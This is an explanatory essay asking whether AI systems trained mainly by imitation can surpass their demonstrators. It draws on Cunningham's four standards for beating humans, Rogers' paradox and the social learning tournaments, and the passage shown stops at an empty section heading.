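# Can systems trained mainly by imitation exceed their demonstrators?

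## The claim that imitation sets a ceiling

Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce or predict what others do, without telling it how well they did. The people or systems whose behaviour it learns from are called its demonstrators. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained like this can become better than its demonstrators, partly because they mean different things by "better".

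### Copying, and trial and error

The first and largest stage of a language model's training is called pretraining. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares it to autocomplete. A neural network takes in a text one word at a time and gives a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly so that the word the author actually wrote gets a higher probability in similar contexts. After a trillion words or more, the result is a base model.

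The usual measure of error in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose 100 people complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and 60 write Canberra and 40 write Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability p and Sydney the rest has an average error of −(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)). This is lowest, at about 0.67, when p is 0.6. A model that is almost certain of the right answer, with p at 0.99, has an error of about 1.85, so training penalizes it for being more accurate than the people it imitates.

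Reinforcement learning uses a different signal. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If Canberra earns one point and Sydney none, the expected score is p, and training pushes p towards 1 regardless of how many people believe the answer is Sydney. This requires a verifier, meaning anything that can distinguish a better attempt from a worse one, such as a proof checker or the result of a game. Present-day chatbots are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

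### The argument for a ceiling

The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes an everyday version of the argument, heard at a housewarming party, that human knowledge must limit language models because they learn from what humans have written.

The Canberra arithmetic supports a stronger form of the claim. If training rewards a system only for matching people, the system gains nothing by doing better than they do, and it is penalized for being right wherever they are wrong. More data and computing power only make the match closer. Differences in skill among the demonstrators don't help either, since an exact copy of a mixture of people cannot, on average, beat the best of them. And because training includes no measure of success, improvements and blunders both count simply as departures from what people do.

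David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, hold that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They point out that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from each stage to the next by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that cannot do the same becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They extend the argument to reinforcement learning in which an expert scores proposals before anyone has tried them, because such a system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

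Interviewed alone by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton gave a blunter version of the claim. He said language models are about "mimicking people, doing what people say you should do". In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can check its beliefs about what is right. Sutton sees no equivalent check in next-word prediction. Patel objected that the next word is itself a check, since the model predicts it and then adjusts to the error. Sutton answered that the next word shows only what the model should output, not what the world will do in response. Patel also asked why imitation could not be a starting point for reinforcement learning. Sutton's answer to this was weaker. He conceded that nothing in principle makes this bad, but argued from earlier AI research, in which people who began with human knowledge got stuck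 relying on it. He also made an exception for mathematics, where finding a proof gives a system a goal.

The Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik reach a similar position from the study of children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), they describe language models as "efficient and powerful imitation engines", a cultural technology like writing, print and libraries. They contrast faithfully passing on what others think with processes such as perception and science, which test ideas against the outside world. They leave more room for novelty than Sutton does. They point out that none of a Wikipedia entry's editors could have produced it alone, and that someone who knows a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. But they doubt that imitation extends to problems unlike any in the data. In their own test of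 finding new uses for everyday objects, children did better than the language models of 2023.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes learning to predict a behavior from learning to produce it. A person who watches someone else learns to predict what they will do, but does not automatically start doing it too. For example, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. In pretraining, however, a language model that learns that the letter "a" comes next in some context has thereby learned to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". The difference matters for the ceiling because a language model that has learned to predict a chess player's blunder will, by default, play it, while a spectator who foresees the blunder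 need not make it in her own games.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) has since argued for a narrower limit, that imitation cannot teach a model to keep learning as people do. A person's brain changes over months of studying a new field, while a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contain no trace of linear algebra. He predicts that even with a stack of textbooks in its prompt, the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond them, because each concept makes sense only to a reader who has already absorbed the ones before. A commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them step by step, but Byrnes considers such notes just more textbook material. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote, so his claim remains a prediction. It also concerns only learning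 new concepts after training, so a model could fail Byrnes's test and still beat people at many things they already do.

### Ways past the demonstrators

The economist Tom Cunningham's formal model of the question, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), includes the ceiling as a special case. In that case, one person writes down everything she has observed, and a machine with the same prior assumptions about the world learns from her notes. The machine ends up with exactly her beliefs, including the false ones. If she writes down only part of what she has seen, it does worse than she does. The machine can do better than she does only if something about its situation differs from hers, and Cunningham lists five such differences.

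The simplest is noise. The earlier model learned the 60:40 split between Canberra and Sydney. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is right every time, while 40 of its 100 demonstrators are wrong. This rule changes how answers are chosen, not how the model is trained, and the strong form of the ceiling argument leaves out this step. The rule helps only if the errors are in the minority. If 60 people had written Sydney, it would have made the model wrong every time.

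A second difference is breadth. Bowman estimates that a language model is trained on more than 10,000 times as much data as any human takes in. Cunningham adds that people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology, because imitation passes on errors when the people who write most about a subject are the least informed.

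A system that learns from many people can also produce answers that none of them had. In Cunningham's example, the world contains three unknown quantities, w₁, w₂ and w₃. One person has observed the sum w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and also w₁ − w₂ + w₃. Another has observed the same sum and w₁ + w₂ − w₃. Neither can work out w₁ − w₂ − w₃, but a machine that learns from both can, using only what they observed. It adds the two observations that differ and subtracts the shared sum. If the sum is 8 and the other two observations are 4 and 6, the answer is 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. Cunningham calls this interpolation.

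The fourth difference is better prior assumptions, which could let a machine find a pattern that its demonstrators recorded without noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (2025), using a thought experiment about the astronomer Tycho Brahe's notebooks. They argue that human writing includes records of things the writers could not predict, so a system that predicts the writing well enough must understand those things better than the writers did. They conclude that "there's no theoretical impediment to the very idea of exceeding your teacher", but grant that the language models of early 2025 did not seem to be quite at that point yet.

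The last item on Cunningham's list is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or a beautiful picture without being able to make one. A machine that has learned their judgments can search for the text or picture that scores highest. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though it is unclear whether the human writers were trying to write what the raters wanted. But searching for high scores is not strictly imitation. Bowman's second reason for thinking that models can outperform people is that developers usually add reinforcement learning, which is not strictly imitation either. Both men are right that such systems can surpass people, but these examples don't contradict the claim that imitation alone sets a ceiling.

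### Four standards for "exceed"

Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of beating humans. Write a for the correct answer to a question, s for the system's answer, hᵢ for the answer of person i, and E for the average over all questions. The system's error is E[(s − a)²], and it must be no larger than:

- **Weak:** the error of the average person, which is the mean over all people of E[(hᵢ − a)²].
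- **Medium:** the error of the averaged answer, E[(h̄ − a)²], where h̄ is the mean of everyone's answers to a question.
- **Strong:** the error of the best single person, the smallest E[(hᵢ − a)²].
- **Super-strong:** the error left after taking the best person on each question separately, E[minᵢ (hᵢ − a)²].

An invented example with three people and three questions shows how far these can come apart.

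| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Person A | 10 | 26 | 36 | 24 |
| Person B | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Person C | 7 | 17 | 30 | 6 |
| Average of the three answers | 11 | 21 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Best person on each question | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| System | 12 | 22 | 31 | 3 |

The system's error is 3. It easily passes the weak standard, because the average person's error is 18, and it passes the strong standard, because the best individual, person C, has an error of 6. It fails the medium standard, because the three people's mistakes largely cancel out when their answers are averaged, and it fails the super-strong standard, because on every question somebody has the exact answer. It would be true to report that the system outperforms every human tested, but someone who could ask all three people would have no use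 for it, because averaging their answers gives a smaller error.

Neither the medium nor the strong standard is always harder to pass. If all the mistakes in the table were overestimates of the same size, person B would have answered 36 on the third question, and person C would have answered 13 and 23 on the first two. Each person's error would stay the same, but the error of the averaged answer would rise from 0.67 to 11.3, and the system would then pass the medium standard too.

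According to Cunningham, imitation can easily meet the first three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise, while the super-strong standard requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. That is a little too strict for numerical questions, where averaging alone is sometimes enough. If the correct answer is 10 and two people guess 4 and 16, each is off by 6, but their average is correct. Still, the super-strong standard is closest to what Silver and Sutton mean when they write about new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, which by definition nobody has yet produced. A system could therefore beat the average person, or even the best one, without refuting them.

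All four standards also require a correct answer that does not depend on human opinion. For example, a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so no machine can be better than everyone at understanding it. Many tests of AI use human labels as the answer key. Cunningham notes that a system that had overtaken people would appear to be making mistakes on those tests. As of 2023, he had found no clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could.

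### Three senses of "mainly"

Few current systems learn by imitation alone, so the claim also depends on what counts as training *mainly* by imitation. One measure is the share of the training data that comes from human demonstrations. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, started from about 100,000 human proofs and, according to Silver and Sutton, then generated 100 million of its own. Only about one proof in a thousand was therefore a human demonstration.

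Another measure is the share of computing power. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that companies now use more of it for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he cited what people say on Twitter, so his claim deserves little weight. Computing power is also a poor guide to learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and comparatively little to change the model.

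The third measure, the share of the skill gained, is the most relevant to a ceiling and the hardest to pin down. Byrnes credits imitation with 99% of what language models can do, and illustrates the idea with admittedly made-up odds of correctly answering a hard proof question. An untrained network has a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning with a verifier to 30%. If the gain is measured in factors of ten, pretraining supplies 47 of roughly 49.5, or 95%. If it is measured in problems solved, pretraining supplies 0.1 of the 30 percentage points and reinforcement learning supplies the rest. The same training history can therefore look like almost pure imitation or almost pure trial and error. Factors of ten are the better measure of where a system's repertoire came from, and problems solved are the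 better measure of what made it useful.

### Copying as a subject of study

Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how skills, beliefs and customs change as people pass them on, took up these questions before machine learning researchers did, and have had mathematical models of copying since the 1980s. They call imitation in the wide sense social learning, which *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines as learning influenced by observing another individual or that individual's products. The alternative is individual learning, in which each person finds out what works by trial and error, usually with some effort or risk. The paper describes culture as evolving through three processes: variation, which supplies different ways of doing things; transmission, which spreads them; and selection, which makes some more common than others.

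Patel brought this field into his argument with Sutton by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, find the right bait and prepare the meat safely. In Henrich's account, each generation copies its elders and makes small adjustments, until the skill exceeds what any one person could have invented. Sutton accepted this, but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". His position is close to that of the Berkeley psychologists Yiu and colleagues, who also hold that imitation would be useless if nobody innovated. This leaves open how much innovation a population of copiers needs, and what else could replace it.

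We can compare Arctic hunters, chess programs and language models by asking four questions about each. First, what did the learner copy? It may have copied one demonstrator or many, and only their actions or also their records of the world. Second, where did any new information come from? It may have come from experiments or lucky copying errors, or there may have been none, as in Cunningham's example of the three quantities, where the machine only combined what two people already knew. Third, what selected the better variants? This could be a verifier, a choice of whom to copy, or a rule such as always giving the most common answer. Fourth, which demonstrators did the learner exceed, and by which of the four standards?

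## Rogers' model: a population of copiers in a changing world

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out how far copying can spread before a population has too few people who find things out for themselves. In a dispute about human evolution, many researchers had assumed that natural selection could have produced a capacity for culture only if culture helped people survive and reproduce. Rogers tested this assumption on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which can learn either from its surroundings or from other snerdwumps. Copying spreads because it takes little effort, but once it has spread, the average snerdwump is no better off than if copying had never evolved. Researchers now call this Rogers' paradox.

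### Individual learners and copiers

A snerdwump needs to behave in a way that suits its environment, for example by eating the right foods. An individual learner finds out what works by trial and error, as rats do with unfamiliar food. This takes time and energy, and it risks poisoning. A copier adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Sometimes the environment changes and the old behaviour stops working. This doesn't affect individual learners, who ignore past behaviour, but copiers keep doing what used to work. Young snerdwumps inherit their parent's way of learning, so whichever way leads to more offspring becomes more common.

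Rogers assumed that individual learning always succeeds. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) allows it to fail, so copiers can be correct more often than individual learners. Suppose that correct behaviour has a payoff of 1 and incorrect behaviour has a payoff of 0. Individual learning finds the correct behaviour with probability z = 0.66 and reduces the learner's payoff by c = 0.05. In each generation, the world changes with probability u = 0.01, making every existing behaviour incorrect. An individual learner's average payoff is z − c = 0.61, whatever anyone else does.

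A copier's earnings depend on q, the share of the population that behaves correctly. Copying works if the other person was right and the world has not changed since, which has probability (1 − u)q. If a share x of the population learns individually and the rest copy, the long-run average of q satisfies

q = xz + (1 − x)(1 − u)q, and therefore q = xz / (1 − (1 − x)(1 − u)).

| Share learning individually (x) | Share behaving correctly (q) | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Average payoff |
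|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.653 (for the first copier) | 0.61 | 0.610 |
| 50% | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.61 | 0.628 |
| 36% | 0.648 | 0.642 | 0.61 | 0.630 |
| 12.3% | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.61 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.61 | 0.552 |
| 1% | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.61 | 0.331 |

The first copier does well because she avoids the 0.05 penalty for learning individually and loses less than 0.01 by being a generation out of date. But as copying spreads, more people copy someone who also copied, so the information gets older. On average, a copied behaviour goes back 1/x generations to the person who discovered it, where x is the share of the population that learns individually. That is two generations when x is 50% and 20 when x is 5%.

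The share of copiers stops growing when (1 − u)q = z − c, which here gives q = 0.616 and x = 0.123. If copying spreads further, individual learners earn more than copiers and become more common again. At equilibrium everyone earns 0.61, the same as in a population without copiers. The share behaving correctly is lower, at 62% rather than 66%, but this is offset because fewer individuals lose c by learning for themselves.

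The table also shows that copying can benefit the population, whose average payoff would peak at 0.630 with 36% learning individually. The population would not stay at that mix, because copiers would still have a higher payoff than individual learners. Each new copier makes everyone else's information slightly more out of date, without any penalty to itself. The result therefore resembles overfishing, and Deffner and McElreath (2022) remark in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* that it is paradoxical only in that it clashes with many researchers' intuitions.

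At the balance point, q equals (z − c)/(1 − u), so the more fitness is lost to individual learning (c), the fewer people behave correctly. If c rises from 0.05 to 0.30, only 1.2% of the population still learns individually and only 36% behave correctly, although anyone who tried alone would succeed 66% of the time. Rogers drew a similar conclusion from his version. He expected theories that ignore culture to predict foragers' choice of food better than their hunting techniques, which are much easier to copy than to work out alone.

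Rogers thought human culture was obviously useful, and took his model to show that nobody had yet explained why. He listed several things he had left out. His copiers do not favour successful people or better behaviours, improve on what they copy, or consider the quality of the available information before deciding how to learn. The model also leaves out the possibility that people choose which of their behaviours to show others, which he did not list.

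### Copying first and checking afterwards

Each snerdwump learns the same way all its life, while people can switch. In *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024) treat the paradox as an example of how much a model can leave out when its agents are too simple. They count switching between strategies and choosing whom to imitate among the main remedies.

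The remedy that Enquist and colleagues proposed is the critical learner, who copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour turns out not to work. Suppose that everyone is a critical learner, that they can see at no cost whether a behaviour works, and that the world has just changed. Every copied behaviour fails, so everyone tries individually and 66% succeed. In the next generation, 66% copy something that works. The other 34% try for themselves and about two-thirds of them succeed, which brings the total to 88%. A generation later it is 96%, and then 99%. Allowing for occasional changes in the world, the long-run average is

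q = z / (1 − (1 − z)(1 − u)) = 0.66 / 0.6634, or about 99.5%.

This population does better because it keeps successes and discards failures, so each generation has to solve only what the previous one left unsolved. Its members are no better at individual learning than before, and none tries more than once. In an average generation, about 1.5% of the population learns individually, and the average payoff is 0.994 instead of 0.61. Even if individual learning worked only 10% of the time, about 92% of the population would behave correctly in the long run.

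All of this depends on learners being able to recognise failure, as a verifier does in language model training. The check can be imperfect. If learners misjudge a copied behaviour one time in ten, rejecting some that work and keeping some that don't, 94% still end up behaving correctly. If their judgement is no better than a coin toss, the figure is 65%, slightly worse than if everyone had learned individually. Chance then decides who copies and who experiments, which takes us back to Rogers' original model.

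Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once critical learning is common, other strategies cannot displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning, or the environment is highly variable. Its stability depends very little on how often individual learning succeeds.

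Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, gave a more general condition in 1995. Copying raises the average payoff only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, not if it merely spares copiers the effort of learning. As the table above shows, copiers and individual learners earn the same when they coexist in balance, so the average is whatever an individual learner earns. Critical learning meets the condition because it uses trial and error only where copying has failed. Letting improvements accumulate also meets it, according to an article from The Leakey Foundation. A bow varies in length, width, taper and curve, and small changes are easier to get right than large ones, so a bowmaker who starts from a good design can make improvements that they could not make from scratch.

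Differences in survival can also filter out incorrect behaviour. Deffner and McElreath gave Rogers' model a population of mixed ages in which only the young learn. When correct behaviour affected only how many offspring an individual had, the share behaving correctly levelled off at 50%, the success rate they had set for individual learning. When they let correct behaviour improve survival, older individuals were more likely to be right, because many of those who were wrong had died. The young who copied adults benefited from this without judging the behaviour themselves, and copiers came to make up 98% of the population. Because so few individuals were experimenting, the population recovered slowly after each change in the environment, but everyone ended up behaving correctly if the environment then stayed the same for long enough.

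Better judgement about whom to copy has a similar effect. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, modelled learners who use a visible marker, such as age group, to find people who face the same conditions as they do. Suppose that 80% of a population copies and that the marker makes each copy 5 percentage points more likely to be right. In a stable environment, the share behaving correctly settles 20 points above the success rate of individual learning, because each generation copies people who already had the same advantage. The make-up of the population limits this gain. When they added a penalty that grows with the number of copiers, Rogers' result returned and the average payoff fell to that of individual learners, although accuracy stayed higher. Copying can therefore make a population more skilled without making it better off,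 if competition uses up the gains.

### An AI that copies the average

Language models and people now learn from each other. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) studied this loop in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* by adding an AI system to a simulated population of 1,000 agents. Individual learning succeeds with probability 0.66, less a 5% penalty, and the world changes with probability 0.01 at each step. Agents who behave correctly survive a step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning. Each simulation ran for 200,000 steps, and the results are averages over the last 50,000.

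After every step, the AI adjusts to match the population. If 58% of the agents behave correctly, an agent who consults the AI has a 58% chance of learning the correct behaviour, and consulting it carries no penalty.

Without any copying, the population scores 0.58 on what the researchers call collective world understanding. This is the product of 0.95 (the penalty for individual learning), 0.66 (its success rate) and 0.93 (survival). (The payoff of 0.61 in the earlier example is on a different scale, because it subtracts the penalty and leaves survival out.) With the AI available, the score is still 0.58. It also stayed the same when the researchers increased the penalty for copying other people or made copying them less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive. This follows from Rogers' argument, because an AI that is right exactly as often as the average person adds no information,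 and it draws agents away from individual learning until consulting it no longer gives them an advantage.

Collins and colleagues then tried several ways to raise the score. One was to make the AI unavailable whenever agents could expect to do better by learning individually. Agents relied on it much less, but the score did not change. Another was to let agents consult the AI and switch to individual learning if its answer failed, as critical learners do. This raised the score, though by less when the world changed quickly. According to the formula for critical learners, 95% behave correctly when the chance of change is 10% per generation, and 80% do when it is 50%. Under the first policy, an agent judges the source before seeing the answer, while under the second it tests the answer itself.

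Letting the AI learn for itself had a larger effect than any change to how it copied. When learning for itself carried little penalty and usually succeeded, the whole population improved substantially, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. When the penalty was small but the learning was unreliable, the AI often adopted wrong behaviours and passed them on, and the population did worse unless people were already checking. How often the AI updated its copy of the population mattered less. Beyond a certain rate, more frequent updates brought almost no benefit, although very infrequent updates did harm, especially in a fast-changing world.

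Another version of the model assumes that relying on the AI erodes people's own abilities. Each consultation multiplies an agent's chance of learning something on its own by 0.9, so ten consultations cut its success rate from 66% to about 23%. Even a population of critical learners did worse than it would have without the erosion, because fewer of its members could find the answer when the AI was wrong. When agents could also copy other people, which took more effort but didn't erode their skill, the population gradually switched to copying people and kept its high score.

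Collins and colleagues call their simulations highly simplified and say they are meant to build intuition. One simplification that matters a great deal for the ceiling claim is that their AI makes each mistake as often as the population does, like the base model in the earlier example that answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%. A model that always gives its most probable answer behaves quite differently.

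### What changes on a fixed task

The claim that imitation sets a ceiling usually concerns a single learner and a fixed task, but Rogers' result depends on a changing world. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds his model with 10,000 simulated agents, the environment has a one-in-ten chance of changing each generation. Copiers make up about 80% of the population, and the average payoff does not rise. When the environment never changes, copiers take over almost completely and the average payoff rises well above that of individual learners.

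This does not make the copiers more skilled. With u set to zero in the example above, they earn 0.66 where individual learners earn 0.61, but they behave correctly only 66% of the time, the same accuracy as their demonstrators. They earn more because they avoid the cost of individual learning.

The result holds because copiers choose whom to copy at random. A copier who adopted the most common behaviour instead would almost always be right, for the same reason as the model that always answers Canberra, and would meet Cunningham's strong standard. But just after the world changes, only about 8% of Rogers' population behave correctly, so copying the majority would keep the outdated behaviour in place.

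Rogers' copiers also copy only what others do, not their reasons for doing it. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated two kinds of mushroom forager that learn from others. One kind eats or discards whatever another forager does. The other treats another forager's judgement as evidence about which mushrooms are safe, combines it with its own experience, and decides for itself. Taylor-Davies describes the first kind as pure free-riders who add no independent information. The second kind does add some, and as it spread, individual learners became dispensable and vanished almost at once. However, a wrong cue can distort this kind of learner's later decisions as well as its current one. Text contains observations and arguments as well as conclusions, so a language model has access to more than Rogers' copiers do, and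 Rogers' result is a poor guide to what the model can work out from them.

The model better supports a narrower part of Silver and Sutton's case. They imagine an agent trained on the thought of an earlier century, which cannot find out that its physics is wrong. Rogers' copiers are in the same position after the world changes. However many there are and however faithfully they copy, none can behave correctly again until someone tries something new. At u = 0.01, this takes 12% of the population at the balance point, but an average of 1.5% is enough in a population of critical learners. So how much innovation copiers need depends heavily on whether they can tell when a copy has failed.

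Even the critical learners, though, only become more reliable at something that one person can discover alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observe that most social learning in other animals is of this kind. Young rats acquire a taste for a new food by smelling it on other rats' fur, but any of them could have learned to eat it without help. Human culture has also produced skills that no individual could have invented. This model cannot explain how, because it has only one correct behaviour, which a lone learner finds two times in three.

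## The social learning tournaments: why copying often beats innovating

In Rogers' model, each snerdwump knows one behaviour and shows it to copiers whether it works or not. People usually know several ways of doing something and use the one that has worked best for them. This difference mattered a great deal in a computer tournament described in *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010). The biologist Luke Rendell and his co-organisers, including Boyd and Enquist, offered €10,000 for the best rule for deciding when to copy, when to experiment and when to use what one already knows.

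### The first tournament

The simulated world contained 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had a small payoff and a few had a large one, because the organisers drew the payoffs from an exponential distribution. In the standard setting, each payoff had a 1% chance per round of changing to a new random value. An agent made one of three moves in each round:

- **Innovate** revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
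- **Observe** revealed, with some error, a behaviour that another agent was using and what it paid.
- **Exploit** used a behaviour that the agent already knew. Only this move earned anything.

Every move took one round, so innovating took no longer than copying. Copying even had some disadvantages, since an agent might observe a behaviour it already knew, and 5% of the time it learned a random behaviour instead of the one it observed.

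Agents had a one-in-fifty chance of dying each round. Newborns who knew nothing replaced them, usually inheriting their parent's strategy. Agents with higher average earnings had more offspring. The organisers received 104 entries. Each entry competed against every other in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under many conditions. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a simulation.

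Entries scored higher the more of their learning was copying, but lower the more time they spent learning at all, since a round of learning earns nothing. Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap of Queen's University in Canada submitted the winner, discountmachine, and at least 95% of its learning was copying. *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament* (Fogarty, Rendell and Laland, 2012) reports that discountmachine could innovate only in the founding generation of a new simulation.

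To decide when to copy, discountmachine first estimated how fast the world was changing. It divided the number of payoff changes it had noticed by the number of rounds for which it had known the behaviours, which gave a chance of change per round, p. If it had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, it expected the behaviour to pay

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ),

where m is its estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours. The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that the payoff has not changed since. Suppose that a behaviour paid 10 when the agent learned it ten rounds ago, and that the average is 2. If p is 1%, the agent expects 9.2 now, and if p is 5%, it expects 6.8. The program then calculated whether more learning was likely to bring in more over time than carrying on with what it knew. As a result, its copying coincided with changes in the environment. A less successful entry, SpyNWork,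 simply ignored anything it had learned more than 25 rounds earlier, however stable the world was.

### A sample that demonstrators have already filtered

The organisers had not expected copying to do so well when innovating was just as easy. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves added nothing to the agent's repertoire, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour. Copying still worked well because agents playing Exploit chose the best behaviour they knew. A copier therefore saw only behaviours that other agents had already selected as their best, while an innovator got a random one.

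If payoffs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of n random behaviours has an average payoff of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, compared with 1 for a single random behaviour.

| Behaviours the demonstrator has tried | Average payoff of the best one | Chance that it beats a new random behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.28 | 83% |
| 10 | 2.93 | 91% |
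| 20 | 3.60 | 95% |

In one round, a newborn who copies a demonstrator with ten behaviours gets the best of ten draws, while one who innovates gets a single draw, worth about a third as much on average. The innovator needs ten rounds to do as well as the copier.

Copiers don't need to know a behaviour's payoff. Strategies that relied on copying still did well when errors made the reported payoffs useless. But when the organisers changed the simulation so copiers could not benefit from the demonstrators' choices, copying did poorly. They also rewrote discountmachine so it could learn only by innovating, and this version came last among the finalists. Competing directly with the original, it established itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

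This weakens one part of the argument for a ceiling. Pretraining includes no measure of success, but a learner can do without one if its demonstrators have already used their own to choose what to do.

The filter does not make the copier better than the demonstrator, though, because the same behaviour yields the same payoff for both. If a copier watched five demonstrators who had each tried ten different behaviours, and kept the best behaviour she saw, she would have the best of 50 draws, worth 4.50 on average, but so would one of the demonstrators. In Cunningham's terms, she does much better than the average person but only as well as the best one.

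A copier can earn more than her demonstrator without being more skilled, because she spends fewer rounds learning. In a life of 50 rounds with fixed payoffs, a demonstrator who innovates for ten rounds has 40 left to earn 2.93 per round, for a total of 117. A copier who observes once has 49 rounds left at the same payoff, for a total of 144.

### Who supplies the new behaviours

Copying still depends on someone trying new behaviours. In the tournament, copying errors introduced some of them. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that when agents only copied and never made errors, the number of behaviours known to the population fell almost to zero.

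When copying was error-free, discountmachine still won as long as its rivals innovated, but it did much worse on its own. Populations made up of only one high-ranking strategy tended to earn less than populations of a lower-ranking one, which the organisers attributed to a "parasitic effect" of heavy copying. As in Rogers' model, the strategy that spreads does not leave the population best off. Economic models predict a similar shortage of exploration when people can learn from each other's results, but according to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, the evidence from human experiments is mixed.

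Copying helps a population retain knowledge. When more than about 70% of learning was copying, the agents collectively usually knew all 100 behaviours, although most of them used the same one or two. Knowledge of a behaviour could outlast its discoverer by hundreds of generations, so alternatives were available when the environment changed.

### The refinement paradox

Agents in the first tournament could find better behaviours but could not improve the ones they knew. A second tournament, with €25,000 in prize money, added a move called Refine, which raises the payoff of a behaviour the agent already knows. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for its 51 entries. Each refinement adds less than the one before, but about ten are enough to raise a behaviour's payoff above that of the best unrefined one. An agent that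 copies the behaviour also gets all its refinements.

The researchers used regression to relate each entry's score to how it spent its time. The coefficient was −0.80 (standard error 0.08) for the share of moves spent on learning, including refining, and +0.38 (standard error 0.08) for the share of learning that was copying. So the best entries again learned little, and mostly by copying. Entries that refined scored slightly lower than those that did not, but the coefficient (−0.06) is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence for this difference is weaker.

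Miu and colleagues call the result a refinement paradox because everyone is better off in a population with a history of refinement, but refining usually doesn't benefit the agent who does it. If a behaviour yields 10 per round and refining it adds 1, the refiner gives up one round's payoff of 10 and needs ten more rounds to recover it. Later, when the behaviour yields 40 and the next refinement adds only 0.5, recovery takes 80 rounds, while the average agent lives for 50. Other agents can copy the improvement in a single round.

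The winner, farsightpolymorph, again by Cownden and Lillicrap, and the next three entries all refined only under restricted conditions. While behaviours were still poor, clever refiners did better than blind copiers, which observe once and exploit that behaviour for the rest of their lives. Once behaviours were highly refined, blind copiers could invade a population of clever refiners, because almost anything they copied was better than what they could have found for themselves. Farsightpolymorph did well partly because it stopped refining when it estimated that behaviours had reached this point, and then acted much like a blind copier.

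In most of these simulations, the population ended up with higher payoffs than any behaviour available at the start could provide. Refinement produced these gains over the early demonstrators, and copying spread them. However, the tournament made refinement unrealistically easy, since every attempt succeeded. Populations also converged on very few behaviours, and in one run everybody ended up knowing and using the same one.

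### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

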